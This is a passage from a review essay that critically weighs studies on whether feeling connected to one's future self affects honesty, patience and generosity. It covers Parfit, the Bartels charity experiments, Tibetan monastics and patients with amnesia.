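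It is less clear that the link works as the theory says. Students in both tasks were anonymous and ran little risk of punishment, so Hershfield and colleagues suggest that those who felt close to their future selves were deterred by having to live with their guilt. But guilt over a few dollars would presumably come within hours, while the circles measure closeness to the self in ten years. The time scales matched just as poorly in the 2009 study of patience.

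Hershfield and colleagues answer that people who feel closer than others to their future selves at one distance may feel closer at every distance. The students would then rank in the same order over a single evening as over ten years, but the differences between them over an evening would still be tiny. The researchers also suggest that people may avoid cheating to keep a good opinion of themselves. This idea fits the ten-year scale better, because a student who expects to be much the same person in ten years can't dismiss a lie as something her former self did.

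### Writing about the future self

Hershfield and colleagues ran an experiment with 86 adults to test whether feeling close to the future self makes people disapprove more of dishonesty. One group read that people stay much the same at the core, then listed ways they would be similar in ten years. The other group listed what the world would be like in ten years. Both groups then rated the negotiating tactics. The group that wrote about themselves was more disapproving, averaging 2.61 on the seven-point scale against 3.19 for the other group (p = 0.046). The groups did not differ significantly on tactics that most people find acceptable, such as making an extreme opening offer.

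The manipulation check was weak, as writing about the future self raised similarity by 0.37 standard deviations, which was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Yet the writing changed attitudes to the tactics by 0.44. In the earlier survey, people who differed by one standard deviation in similarity differed by only 0.17 in attitudes. At that rate, an increase of 0.37 should have changed attitudes by about 0.06, a seventh of what the experiment found. A single question measures similarity imprecisely, and correcting for that would narrow the gap but not close it. Most of the effect, if it is real, must have come from something other than increased similarity.

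It is also unclear which group changed. The 145 adults in the earlier survey, who had written nothing, averaged 2.56 on the same tactics, almost exactly the same as the people who wrote about their future selves. Writing about the world in ten years may have made the comparison group more tolerant of these tactics, or that group may have been more tolerant to begin with. The two studies drew on different people, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it gives little sign that thinking about the future self made anyone stricter than usual.

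### Letters and virtual mirrors

Jean-Louis van Gelder, a criminologist, has led the longest series of attempts to change behavior by getting people to think about their future selves. He starts from the view that offenders tend to focus on the present, and he suspects that they have trouble picturing themselves later in life. His work therefore concentrates on how vividly people imagine their future selves rather than on how similar or connected to them they feel.

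In *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency* (2013), van Gelder, Hershfield and Nordgren asked one group to write a letter to the person they would be in 20 years, and another group to write to the person they would be in three months. Both groups then read short scenarios that offered a chance to break the law. The people who had written to the more distant self were less inclined to break it.

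Their second study observed actual cheating. Participants saw either their present face or their aged face in a virtual mirror, as in the 2011 study of retirement saving, and then took a trivia quiz with a cash bonus for a high score. Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues (2015), in *Friends with My Future Self*, explain that the quiz was so hard that almost nobody could earn the bonus honestly, but the answers were on the last page of the booklet, so a high score was a sign of cheating. Participants who had seen their aged face were significantly less likely to claim a high score.

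Wu, Cheng and Chiou obtained similar results without virtual reality. In *Episodic Future Thinking about the Ideal Self Induces Lower Discounting* (2017), they asked some students in Taiwan to describe their ideal selves and then imagine, in detail, three events that would happen if they became like that within a year. In the first experiment, with 90 students, those who did this had a lower discount rate (k) than those who filled in an unrelated questionnaire. They also made fewer delinquent choices in scenarios, including one about buying stolen goods online. In the second experiment, the same exercise reduced cheating on a puzzle task.

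Wu and colleagues report that the lower discount rate statistically accounted for the lower tendency to cheat, which ties honesty to patience more directly than the 2012 studies did. However, their instructions gave "moral" as an example of how students might describe their ideal selves. A student who has just spent several minutes imagining herself as a better person may cheat less for that reason, regardless of how she feels about the future.

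### From the laboratory to daily life

The 2015 study tested the idea in Dutch schools. Pupils aged 16 to 19 at a school in Haarlem became Facebook friends with an avatar of themselves made to look 15 years older. Each day for a week, they answered a message from it that involved imagining their later lives. Pupils at a school in Hoorn did the same with an avatar of their present selves and answered messages about the present. Before and afterwards, both groups reported how often in the past week they had done things such as skipping school, stealing and drinking alcohol.

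Reported misbehavior fell slightly in Haarlem and rose slightly in Hoorn (p = 0.06 for the difference in change). Van Gelder and colleagues also found that pupils whose image of their future self became clearer tended to report less misbehavior (r = -0.23), and a mediation analysis supported the idea that vividness was responsible. But only 87 of the 133 pupils finished the study, and those who dropped out were more often boys, more often from Haarlem and somewhat more delinquent.

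Each school received only one version of the avatar, so anything else that differed between the schools that week could have caused the result. None of the Haarlem pupils who finished the study reported skipping school in either week, but truancy rose in Hoorn, and that rise accounts for about 40 percent of the difference between the schools. A few canceled lessons or a lenient teacher might have been enough to cause the rise.

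The questionnaire also asked about cheating on tests, the item closest to the kind of honesty examined in the 2012 studies. Van Gelder and colleagues reasonably left it out of their main analysis because they had not checked whether both schools held tests in those weeks. But reported cheating rose a little among pupils who talked to their future selves and fell among the others, the opposite of the expected effect. With this item included, the p-value for the overall difference was 0.14.

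Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, worked with 24 convicted men in the Netherlands, most of them on probation. In virtual reality, each man switched between his present body and one ten years older. He sorted cards describing his habits by whether they were good or bad for his older self, then gave his younger self advice, which the system played back to him.

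A week later, the 21 men the researchers could follow up reported an average of 2.8 kinds of self-defeating behavior in the past seven days, down from 3.3. The drop was not significant even on a one-sided test (p = 0.07). The clearest declines were in drinking and overspending, which are not forms of dishonesty. The study had no randomly assigned comparison group. The researchers later followed 23 other offenders who had no session and found no significant change, but those men had reported fewer such behaviors to begin with. The session made the future self more vivid but did not make the men feel more similar or connected to it, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about connectedness.

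Two randomized trials of a program called FutureU have since tested the approach on first-year university students. In *A Novel Smartphone-Based Intervention Aimed at Increasing Future Orientation* (2023), Mertens, Siezenga and colleagues gave half of 176 students a phone app in which they chatted with an aged version of themselves for three weeks. The app made the future self slightly more vivid after the first week, but it did not reduce self-defeating behavior. Students who used it also became markedly less committed to the goal they had set for the year.

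The second trial is the strongest test of the program so far. In *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 321 students to an improved app, three sessions in virtual reality, or a comparison group that only set goals. This time the manipulation clearly worked. Over three weeks, connectedness to the future self rose by 0.43 standard deviations more in both treated groups than in the comparison group, and the future self also became more vivid.

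Self-defeating behavior did not change. The effects were -0.10 for the app and -0.03 for virtual reality, both in the unwanted direction and neither close to significant. The confidence intervals are consistent with a reduction of about half a behavior on a list of fifteen, but not with a much larger one. The students also did not think more about future consequences, which was supposed to be the link between closeness and honesty in the 2012 survey.

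The trial is a limited test of honesty. Nine in ten of the students were women, most were studying education or psychology, and they may have had few bad habits to begin with. The behaviors measured included lapses such as missing classes, and the students reported on themselves. Van Gelder and colleagues suggest that deep-seated habits need a longer or more focused program. They may be right, but the students did feel closer to their future selves, and this made no visible difference to the behavior they reported.

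### Temptation and everyday kindness

Honesty may depend more on whether people notice that they face a choice between now and later than on how they feel about the future self. Sheldon and Fishbach (2015), in *Anticipating and Resisting the Temptation to Behave Unethically*, treat dishonesty as a problem of self-control and reason that whatever helps people keep to a diet or a budget should also help them stay honest.

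In one experiment, participants judged workplace misconduct, such as stealing office supplies, calling in sick when well and working slowly to avoid extra tasks. According to Science 2.0's *Why good people do bad things*, participants were less likely to accept such behavior if they had first written about an ethical dilemma and considered six dilemmas together. Thinking about six such acts at once can help a person see how acts that seem harmless on their own could become a habit.

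If dishonesty is a failure of self-control, people with more self-control should cheat less. In the anagram study, they cheated only slightly less (r = -0.19), and the relation was no longer significant after adjustment for closeness to the future self. This suggests that closeness to the future self is not just self-control. It doesn't refute Sheldon and Fishbach, since a person can have plenty of self-control and fail to see that resisting a small lie requires it.

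In a 2023 study they describe for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Simić, Sacchi and Perugini used a phone app to survey 151 Italian adults five times a day for a week. They asked participants how related they felt to their future selves, how much they cared about moral principles such as fairness and loyalty, and whether they had done anything moral since the last survey. People who felt more related to their future selves over the week also cared more about moral principles.

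The repeated prompts also let the researchers compare each person's answers at different times. When participants felt more related to their future selves than usual, they were more likely to report acts that protected others from harm or unfairness, such as helping elderly people in a supermarket. Personality, income and upbringing can't explain this pattern, because they don't change over a few hours. Mood could, since a cheerful person may both feel good about the future and help a stranger.

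The result is more about kindness than honesty, because helping someone in a supermarket means giving something up, while the 2012 account is about resisting a gain. The result is also hard to reconcile with the view that people are more generous when they feel less connected to their future self.

### Few studies observed dishonesty

The studies differ in what they count as dishonest and in whether the researchers only measured how people relate to their future selves or tried to change it.

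| Outcome | Researchers measured the relation to the future self | Researchers tried to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Hershfield and colleagues: negotiating tactics (145 adults) | Hershfield and colleagues: writing experiment (86 adults) |
| Hypothetical choices | Hershfield and colleagues: business dilemmas (147 and 214 adults) | *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*: letters; Wu and colleagues: scenarios (90 students) |
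| Conduct that people reported | SPSP: phone prompts (151 adults) | Van Gelder and colleagues, 2015: Facebook (87 pupils); van Gelder and colleagues, 2022: offenders (21 men); Mertens and colleagues: app (176 students); van Gelder and colleagues, 2026: app and virtual reality (321 students) |
| Conduct that researchers observed | Hershfield and colleagues: attendance (85 students), deception game (27), anagrams (117) | *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*: rigged quiz; Wu and colleagues: puzzle task |

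Hershfield and colleagues think the gap between attitudes and conduct matters little. They cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, in which the known predictors of unethical intentions also predicted unethical behavior, often more strongly. Their own results fit this pattern. The correlation was -0.33 for cheating on the anagrams, and -0.17 and -0.23 for the business dilemmas. But with samples of this size, these differences could easily be due to chance.

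Only two of the experiments designed to change people's relation to their future self measured whether they cheated. One used a virtual mirror meant to make the future self more vivid, and in the other, Wu and colleagues had students imagine an ideal self. Neither was designed to make people feel more connected to the person they would actually become. The 2026 trial did strengthen that connection, but it included no task in which the students could lie.

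## The case that a weaker tie to the future self makes people more generous

A weak tie to the future self may tempt people to cheat, but it could also make them less selfish. Someone who cares little about having money next year has less reason to keep it from people who need it more. Parfit thought he had changed in a similar way.

### Parfit's change of view

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) recalls believing that his identity was a deep fact, separate from the continuity of his body and mind. His life then seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he gave up the belief, the walls disappeared. "Other people are closer," he wrote. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and his death, and more concerned about the lives of others.

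Parfit offered this only as a report of psychological effects, and warned that other people might react differently. His own change of view was incomplete, since he expected always to have some doubts, and reviewing the arguments numbed his natural concern for his future only for a while.

The belief that Parfit lost differs from a feeling of connectedness. *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) distinguishes the claim that identity is less deep than most people suppose from the claim that it holds to a lesser degree when a person has changed a great deal. Parfit's passage about the tunnel is mainly about losing the belief that identity is deep, while psychologists have mostly studied how much people expect to change. Their experiments therefore can't show whether losing that belief would affect others as it affected him. People who deny that a lasting self exists are a closer comparison,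 and Buddhist monks in one study were less generous than other groups.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a woman will receive a dollar in a year and can promise it now to a charity for poor children. She gives her future self a weight of 0.9 and a child she has never met a weight of 0.2. A dollar would do the child four times as much good as it would do her, so donating it counts for 0.8. Keeping it counts for 0.9, so she keeps it. If the weight she gives her future self falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, she donates the dollar.

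The argument assumes that people already care about those they could give to. Someone who didn't care about the recipient at all would have no reason to give, even if she cared very little about herself in a year. In *Selfless giving*, Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols (2013) state this premise and think it usually holds. They expect that most people would send $5 to starving children if the alternative were having the money destroyed.

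The argument also assumes that her concern for the child stays the same when her concern for her future self falls. Both might depend on a single ability, such as taking an interest in people far from her in place or time. If both weights fell by a third, the donated dollar would count for about 0.53 and a dollar kept for her future self for 0.6, so she would still keep the money.

Some Kantian critics of Parfit reject the argument at an earlier step. They say that even someone who accepts Parfit's theory of what a person is has good practical reasons to set it aside when deciding what to do. Anomaly discusses these replies in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* and thinks they fail. Even if they succeed, they show only that a weaker tie is no reason to give more, and people might give more anyway.

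### Six dollars for Save the Children

Bartels and colleagues ran four studies to test this idea. In the first, 125 adults recruited online had a one-in-four chance of winning $6. Each decided in advance how much of any winnings to give to Save the Children, in steps of 50 cents. Half would receive the money in a week and half in a year. They all then rated how connected they felt to the person they would be in a year.

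People who felt more connected to their future selves gave less if they would wait a year for the money (r = -0.26), but connectedness made no difference if they would wait a week (r = 0.04). The argument predicts this pattern, because hardly anyone expects to become a different person within a week. The rating and the money also both concern the self in one year, so the time scales match better than in the 2009 and 2012 studies of patience and cheating.

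With 62 people in the year condition, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about -0.5 and zero. The contrast most important to the argument, between the week and the year, just missed significance in the main analysis (p = 0.07) but reached it when Bartels and colleagues analyzed ranks instead of raw scores. Participants rated their attachment to their future self last, so giving away most of the money might have made them feel less attached to the self who would go without it.

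In the second study, an experiment, Bartels and colleagues gave 155 adults the two-or-ten-reasons task that Bartels and Urminsky had used to change patience. Participants then read that personal characteristics either persist or change. When the payment was a year away, the low-connectedness group gave about 0.8 standard deviations more than the high-connectedness group (p < 0.001). The two groups gave similar amounts when the payment was a week away.

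The experiment is better evidence of causation, but its effect on giving is suspiciously large. The task changed rated connectedness by about one standard deviation. In the first study, people who differed that much in connectedness differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in giving. The reading and the imagined reasons may have changed something besides connectedness, or the experiment may have overestimated the effect by chance.

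### Caring less about oneself or more about others

The third study repeated the experiment with 140 Columbia University students, using only the reading passage. The students had filled in questionnaires about empathy and altruism at least two weeks before, so that the questions would not prompt them to be generous. Again, those who had read about change gave more than the others if the money was a year away, by about 0.56 standard deviations (p = 0.02). If it was a week away, they gave slightly less, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

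The week conditions help to separate the two halves of Parfit's report. If reading about change had made people more concerned about poor children, they should also have given more of next week's money, but they didn't in either experiment. They seem to have given more of next year's money because it had become less valuable to them, rather than because they cared more about others. Each week condition had only 70 to 80 people, so the experiments could have missed a small rise in concern.

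Bartels and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring patience. After the donation, each student made 32 choices between a sum tomorrow and a sum in a year. Students who had read about change chose to wait 18.0 times on average, compared with 21.6 for those who had read about stability. Among students whose $6 was a year away, the more patient ones gave less (r = -0.30). Patience had no relation to giving among those whose money was a week away (r = 0.04).

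This fits the idea that the disconnected students gave more because they discounted their own future. But combining the reported figures suggests that the measured difference in patience explains only about a quarter of the effect. The true share may be higher, because thirty-two hypothetical choices may be a poor measure of concern for the future self.

Bartels and colleagues also checked whether reputation could explain the results. People who feel close to their future selves might behave well because they expect to live with their reputation, which would complicate any comparison between giving and cheating. The students rated how important other people's opinions were to them. These ratings were unrelated to giving (r = 0.02), and the reading passage did not change them. But the study measured this concern with a single question, and the students made their choice online, so reputation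 could still matter when other people are watching.

The data did not support two other explanations either. Students who thought they could invest the money well did not give significantly less, and the passage did not affect how well students thought they could invest. Reading about change did make students expect their tastes to change, but those who expected this gave no more than the rest (r = 0.03).

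### Friends and later selves

Parfit wrote that other people had become closer, which suggests that the recipient matters as well as the giver. In the fourth study, adults in Chicago listed the ten people closest to them, excluding partners and children. In 21 hypothetical decisions, they divided $155 between an amount given now to someone on the list and an amount for themselves at some point in the next 50 years. In a separate session, they rated how connected they felt to each friend and each future self.

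The 68 people who completed both parts correctly gave more when they felt closer to the friend than to the future self. The correlation was strong (0.71) across the average answers to the 21 decisions but much weaker for individuals, with a median of 0.34 among people who divided the money first and 0.10 among those who gave the ratings first. The design also favors the friend, who would get the money at once, while the future self might wait decades. Anyone who discounts delayed money would therefore favor the friend even if connectedness played no part.

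In the final study of *Are Future Selves Really Treated Like Others?*, Molouki (2017) had 180 people divide $10 between themselves now and each of eight recipients, knowing that a random draw would make some of the choices real. Four recipients were acquaintances and four were possible versions of the participant in five years, such as one who was likable but did not need the money. Participants then rated how similar each recipient was to them, how much they liked the recipient, and how needy and deserving the recipient was.

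When an acquaintance and a future self had average ratings on all four scales, the future self received $3.54 and the acquaintance $2.58. Similarity had the weakest influence of the four. Going from 0 to 100 on that scale raised the amount by only about 77 cents, less than the 96-cent gap between the two recipients. Similarity therefore did not fully explain why people favored a future self. In the published version of the work, *Are future selves treated like others?*, Molouki and Bartels (2019) answer the title's question with "Yes and no".

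Molouki's result limits the argument but doesn't refute it. A weaker tie to the future self can lead people to favor a stranger who badly needs the money, such as a child helped by Save the Children. It probably won't make people treat their future selves as just another acquaintance.

### Generous with next year's money, dishonest today

Studies have found that feeling distant from the future self makes people both more generous and more willing to cheat. These findings are compatible because the future self bears the burden in both cases. Giving away next year's money leaves the future self with less, while cheating enriches the present self and leaves the future self with the guilt.

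The student in the earlier example could gain $10 by lying but would later feel guilt as bad as losing $12. Suppose the lie would cost a stranger $10, and she gives strangers' interests a weight of 0.2, so his loss counts for $2. She will also receive a dollar next year, which would do a poor child four times as much good as it would do her, so giving it to the child counts for $0.80. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.9, the guilt and the stranger's loss together count for $12.80, and keeping the dollar counts for $0.90, so she tells the truth and keeps the dollar. At a weight of 0.6, the guilt and the loss count for only $9.20, and keeping the dollar counts for $0.60, so she lies and gives the dollar to the child.

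Parfit's 1973 paper contains a more dramatic case of generosity at the future self's expense. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent. The man who loses the estates will be middle-aged and may no longer share those ideals. But Parfit also thought that his view made it more plausible that people are not bound by promises they made as very different selves, so the older man may not be bound by the young man's word.

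When people give less weight to their future selves, both their present selves and other people matter more by comparison. In the charity studies, nobody could take the $6 immediately, so keeping it could not benefit the present self. If participants had chosen between $4 today for themselves and $6 in a year for the charity, a weaker tie to the future self would have given them no extra reason to choose the charity. The findings therefore apply to things a person can give away now but could not use until later. They are less relevant to a copy that will end within hours, since it has no income next year to give away.

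A weakness of the reconciliation is that it works only for people who care enough about strangers to give them money but not enough to avoid cheating them. In the example, at a weight of 0.7 the student would give the dollar away but would also tell the truth, because the guilt and the stranger's loss would count for $10.40. How often the same person would both give and cheat depends on weights that nobody has measured. None of these studies gave the same people a chance both to donate future money and to cheat for money now.

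The charity studies help address one doubt about Hershfield and colleagues' finding that students who felt close to their future selves cheated less. Those students may simply be nicer or keener to look good, but then one would expect them to give more to charity too. In the first charity study, people who felt close to their future selves gave less of next year's money and no more of next week's. The cheating and charity studies used different people and measures, so this is only modest support for the reconciliation.

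Everyday kindness is harder to explain. In the phone survey of Italian adults, people reported more kind acts when they felt closer than usual to their future selves, but people who generally felt closer did not report more such acts (Simić, Sacchi and Perugini, 2025, *When Future Leads to a Moral Present*). The reconciliation can accommodate this result, because helping a stranger takes time now and may leave the future self with a pleasant memory or a grateful neighbor. But if almost any kind act can count as benefiting the future self, the theory risks explaining whatever people do.

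### Responsibility for future generations

People who feel more connected to their future selves might also think more about their legacy and so become more generous, a possibility mentioned in Scientific American's *When Neglecting One’s Future Benefits Others*. The largest body of evidence pointing this way comes from *A future beyond ourselves* (2025), by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, which combines ten studies with a total of 11,261 Americans. Participants rated how responsible they felt for people who will live after them, for example by saying how much they agreed that the living must protect future generations "even if it means tightening our belts now".

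People who felt closer to their future selves felt more responsible (r = 0.21 among the 7,212 participants who answered both sets of questions). The correlation is small, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in responsibility, but the large sample makes it much more precise than the -0.26 in the first charity study. Responsibility correlated far more strongly with a general habit of considering the consequences of one's actions (r = 0.54). When Law and colleagues analyzed closeness and this habit together in a study of 289 people, closeness still predicted responsibility, but the coefficient was only 0.16.

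Law and colleagues suggest that the mind handles distance in time and distance between people in similar ways, so someone who cares about herself at seventy may find it easier to care about people not yet born. They also draw on the idea that moral concern starts with the self and spreads outward. This casts doubt on the assumption that concern for others stays fixed when concern for the future self falls. They cite earlier research in which people who heavily discounted their own future rewards also tended to discount rewards for strangers and acquaintances.

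Law and colleagues studied 345 people to look for intermediate steps between closeness to the future self and responsibility. People who felt close to their future selves also identified more with future generations, and this identification statistically accounted for a link between closeness and responsibility. Believing that present actions can help future people did not account for that link. However, one of the three questions about identification used the same kind of overlapping circles as the measure of closeness to the future self, which may have inflated the link between identification and closeness.

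Two experiments tested whether closeness to the future self causes the sense of responsibility, with conflicting results. In the first, with 1,598 people in three groups, some participants listed ways they would be the same in 25 years, while a comparison group described their daily routine. Listing these similarities increased closeness by 0.39 standard deviations and responsibility by 0.24. Law and colleagues then repeated the experiment as part of a study of 2,674 people. Closeness rose by a similar amount (d = 0.41), but responsibility was 0.06 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, a nonsignificant difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for this responsibility effect, about -0.18 to 0.05, excludes the 0.24 increase found in the first experiment.

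Law and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be confident the link is causal. They suggest that a short writing task may not reproduce the closeness some people feel all their lives, and that feeling responsible for future generations might instead make people think more about their own futures. They also measured what people said about their duties, whereas Bartels and colleagues measured what people did with money they might really receive.

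The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. In the charity studies, the future self and the charity would receive the money on the same date, so caring little about the future in general could not favor one over the other. Fulfilling a duty to future generations means giving something up now for people who will live much later, and someone who cares little about the future in general will feel less of that duty. Reading a short passage about personal change may therefore make people more willing to give away next year's money, while people who have always felt distant from their future selves may also feel distant from future generations.

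## The case that beliefs about the future self change behavior very little

A man who has never cheated on his taxes may have no opinion about whether he will be the same person in ten years. He may be following a rule he learned as a boy, or feel sick at the thought of lying on a form. If most honesty and patience work like this, people could change their beliefs about their future selves and still behave as before. A copy of this man would also file his taxes honestly, whatever it believed about its own survival.

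If this view is right, people with very unusual ideas about the self and people who can't picture their own future should behave much like everyone else. Researchers have studied both groups: Tibetan monastics, who learn that no self lasts from one moment to the next, and patients with amnesia.

### Monastics who deny that the self lasts

Shaun Nichols, who worked on the charity studies, expected Tibetan monks and nuns to confirm Parfit's prediction about generosity. In *Death and the Self*, Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) compared monastics living in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans. They asked 520 people to rate from 0 to 100 how connected their personality, tastes, values and goals were to those of the person they would be in a week, a year and five years.

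The monastics' average rating across the three dates was 6.1, against 78.7 for the Americans. Every monastic gave a rating of zero for five years ahead, so their ratings for the coming week can't have averaged more than about 18. They also rejected the idea of a core self that stays the same throughout life, almost as firmly as 30 Buddhist scholars said a good Buddhist should. On a list of thoughts that help them face death, 95 percent ticked "There is no self that stays the same across time anyway."

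The doctrine is meant to ease fear of the self's destruction, but the monastics scored far higher on this fear than any other group. Nichols and colleagues measured it with four items from a longer questionnaire about dying within a year. The monastics' total scores on the questionnaire were similar to those of most other groups, so they did not fear death more in every respect.

The next task measured generosity. Participants imagined that they had a disease that would kill them in six months, and that the only available dose of a medicine would give them six more. If they declined it, the dose would go to a stranger with the same disease. They said whether they would take it if it gave the stranger a month or less, two months, and so on up to more than five years. Nearly three quarters of the monastics said they would take it in every case.

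| Group | Connectedness (0 to 100) | Belief in a core self (1 to 7) | Fear of self-annihilation (1 to 7) | Would never give up the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Americans | 78.7 | 5.45 | 3.11 (Christian), 3.33 (nonreligious) | 25.7% (Christian), 31.2% (nonreligious) |

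These answers are very hard to reconcile with the idea that rated connectedness determines how much people care about their future selves. Suppose a monk gives his self a year from now a weight of 0.1, in line with the monastics' low ratings. His six extra months then count for 0.6 of a month. The stranger's five extra years are 60 months, so the monk should hand over the medicine unless he gives the stranger a weight below 0.01. Either most of the monastics cared almost nothing for strangers or, more plausibly, their ratings did not measure how much they cared about their future selves.

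### Why the monastics were more self-protective

The results count against Parfit's prediction, but they don't fully fit the sceptics' view either. If beliefs about the self made no difference, the monastics should have answered like everyone else, but they were much more self-protective. The lay Buddhists' answers fit the sceptics' view better. Lay Tibetans and Bhutanese were far less inclined than Americans to believe in a core self, yet they feared its destruction about as much.

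Nichols and colleagues first checked whether the monastics believed less in an afterlife, which would have explained their fear, and found that they did not. They suspect instead that the monastics still feel like lasting selves, because they remember their own past and imagine their own future as everyone does. Tibetan Buddhism has a rich tradition of autobiography, and its most famous author, Milarepa, writes of finding his mother's bones years earlier and being overcome with grief as something that happened to him.

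On this account, the no-self doctrine changes how monastics think about death but not their everyday sense of self. Hindus and Christians expect a soul to survive death. A Buddhist monastic may feel like one continuing person during life but believe that no self carries over into the next, and so expect death to end the only self he feels he has. Buddhist philosophers anticipated part of this account by distinguishing a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate grasping at the self, which only prolonged meditation can remove.

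The monastics may also have kept the medicine for reasons unrelated to the self. Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics may expect to do more good with six months than a random stranger would, or may have been more honest than the other groups about what they would do. Monastic life differs from lay life in many ways besides its teaching about the self, and lay Tibetans did not do this task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that teaching.

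The fear result may also be flawed, because the monastics could have misread the scale. On the questions about a core self, 1 meant strong disagreement and 7 strong agreement. On the fear questionnaire, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. The monastics' score of 5.74 therefore represents an average mark of 2.26. If they took low numbers to mean disagreement, as on the other questions, their true score would be 2.26, almost exactly the 2.23 that the scholars considered ideal. This may be a coincidence, since bilingual evaluators checked the translations and lay Tibetans, answering in the same language, showed no unusual fear. The medicine task did not use this scale, so a misreading could not explain its result.

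Other answers also give reason for caution about the questionnaires. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked the statement that no self stays the same across time, although as a group they believed in a core self about as strongly as Americans did. Only 60 monastics rated their connectedness, compared with 300 who answered the fear questions and 240 who did the medicine task. The monastics came from two monasteries in a single Buddhist tradition, and many were still in training. They meditated daily, but none was a highly experienced meditator, according to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine.

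In a companion paper, *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues (2015) conclude that growing up in a Buddhist culture often does affect people's ethics and their attitude to death, though not always as the texts predict. Neither paper is direct evidence about patience or honesty, since a monk who would keep the medicine might still save carefully and never lie.

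### Patience without a picture of the future

If people feel like lasting selves because they can remember and imagine experiences, those who can do neither should care less about their future. The best-known case is K.C., a Canadian who lost his memory of every personal experience in a motorcycle accident in 1981. As Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) recount in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, the psychologist Endel Tulving once asked him what he would be doing the next day. K.C. thought for 15 seconds, said he didn't know, and described his state of mind as "blank".

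In *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, Kwan (2015) gave K.C., five other people with amnesia and 20 people without brain damage a standard test of delay discounting. Participants made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of a week to ten years. Someone who could think only about the present might take almost any sum now. Craver and colleagues point out that someone with no grasp of time might instead ignore the delay and always pick the larger amount.

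The patients did neither and, like the comparison group, valued a reward less the longer they had to wait for it. Kwan scored each patient's patience for each amount in standard deviations from the comparison group's average. The twelve scores ranged from -0.66 to 0.84 and averaged -0.04. K.C. scored 0.02 for the $100 and 0.34 for the $2,000.

The six patients differed in how poorly they imagined the future, so K.C.'s scores matter most. L.D. scored at the low end of the normal range, while K.C. scored below the first percentile and still showed ordinary patience.

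Kwan also asked the patients how they had decided. One, D.A., said he had estimated inflation and interest rates, drawing on his former profession. Four of the others, including K.C., mentioned a "gut feeling". When she pressed K.C. on how he would spend the money, he supposed he would put it in the bank. None of the six said they had pictured themselves spending the money. The interviews were informal, but these answers are what one would expect if patience rests on habits and general knowledge.

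K.C. was prudent in other ways too. He had been something of a daredevil before the accident and was calm afterwards. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest percentile for living for present pleasure. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues found no sign that he was reckless or impulsive. All six patients took risks with hypothetical money at normal rates.

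Other researchers have found the same pattern of discounting in different patients. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018) describes a man who could remember nothing of his life before a cardiac arrest. He could imagine fictitious events that did not involve him but not events in his own future, yet his discount rate was normal.

Hershfield and colleagues have suggested that people who feel close to their future selves can better imagine the guilt that would follow a lie. Guilt is a future cost, so it matters whether people can take future costs seriously without imagining them. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) asked six patients with hippocampal damage and 14 healthy people in Boston to choose between losing money now and losing $100 later, and compared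 these choices with their choices about gains. Most people discount losses less than gains, perhaps because they dread the wait. The patients showed this difference too, to a similar degree as the healthy participants.

Patt and colleagues think general knowledge about oneself is enough to produce this effect. A patient who can't imagine next month's bill arriving may still know that he hates owing money. Similarly, someone might avoid a lie because she knows that lying makes her miserable, without picturing the misery. The idea about lying is a guess, though, because nobody in these studies had a chance to cheat.

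The main weakness of the evidence is the small number of patients. Patt and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only a difference of at least 1.26 standard deviations. The largest effects on patience that Bartels and Urminsky reported were about half that size. Comparing six patients with a small control group can therefore rule out a drastic loss of patience in amnesia, but could easily miss effects of the size that psychologists claim for future self-continuity. The evidence is stronger because several groups of patients gave similar results and K.C. fell in the middle of the range.

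The test may also be too easy because the money is hypothetical. In *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) note that rats do become more impatient after damage to the hippocampus, the part of the brain most often damaged in these patients. Rats have to live through each delay and learn from it, while a person answering questions about money in ten years does not. Kwan replies that healthy people discount real and hypothetical money at similar rates, but that does not show that people with amnesia would.

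Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people judge what things are worth, does make people impatient. In *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation*, 12 patients with this damage discounted more steeply than 41 healthy people. The patients also had trouble imagining the future, but this seems unlikely to be the cause, since people with amnesia have the same trouble and remain patient. Patience may depend more on the ability to judge value than on imagination, although Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022) caution in *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought* that patients with this damage may also have trouble orienting themselves toward the future.

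### Practice at imagining the future

Even if people don't need to imagine the future to be patient, doing so might still help. Healthy people become more patient when they imagine a specific future event just before they choose, an effect that Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) call reliable in *A fragile effect*. Recalling past events had a much less consistent effect in their own experiments.

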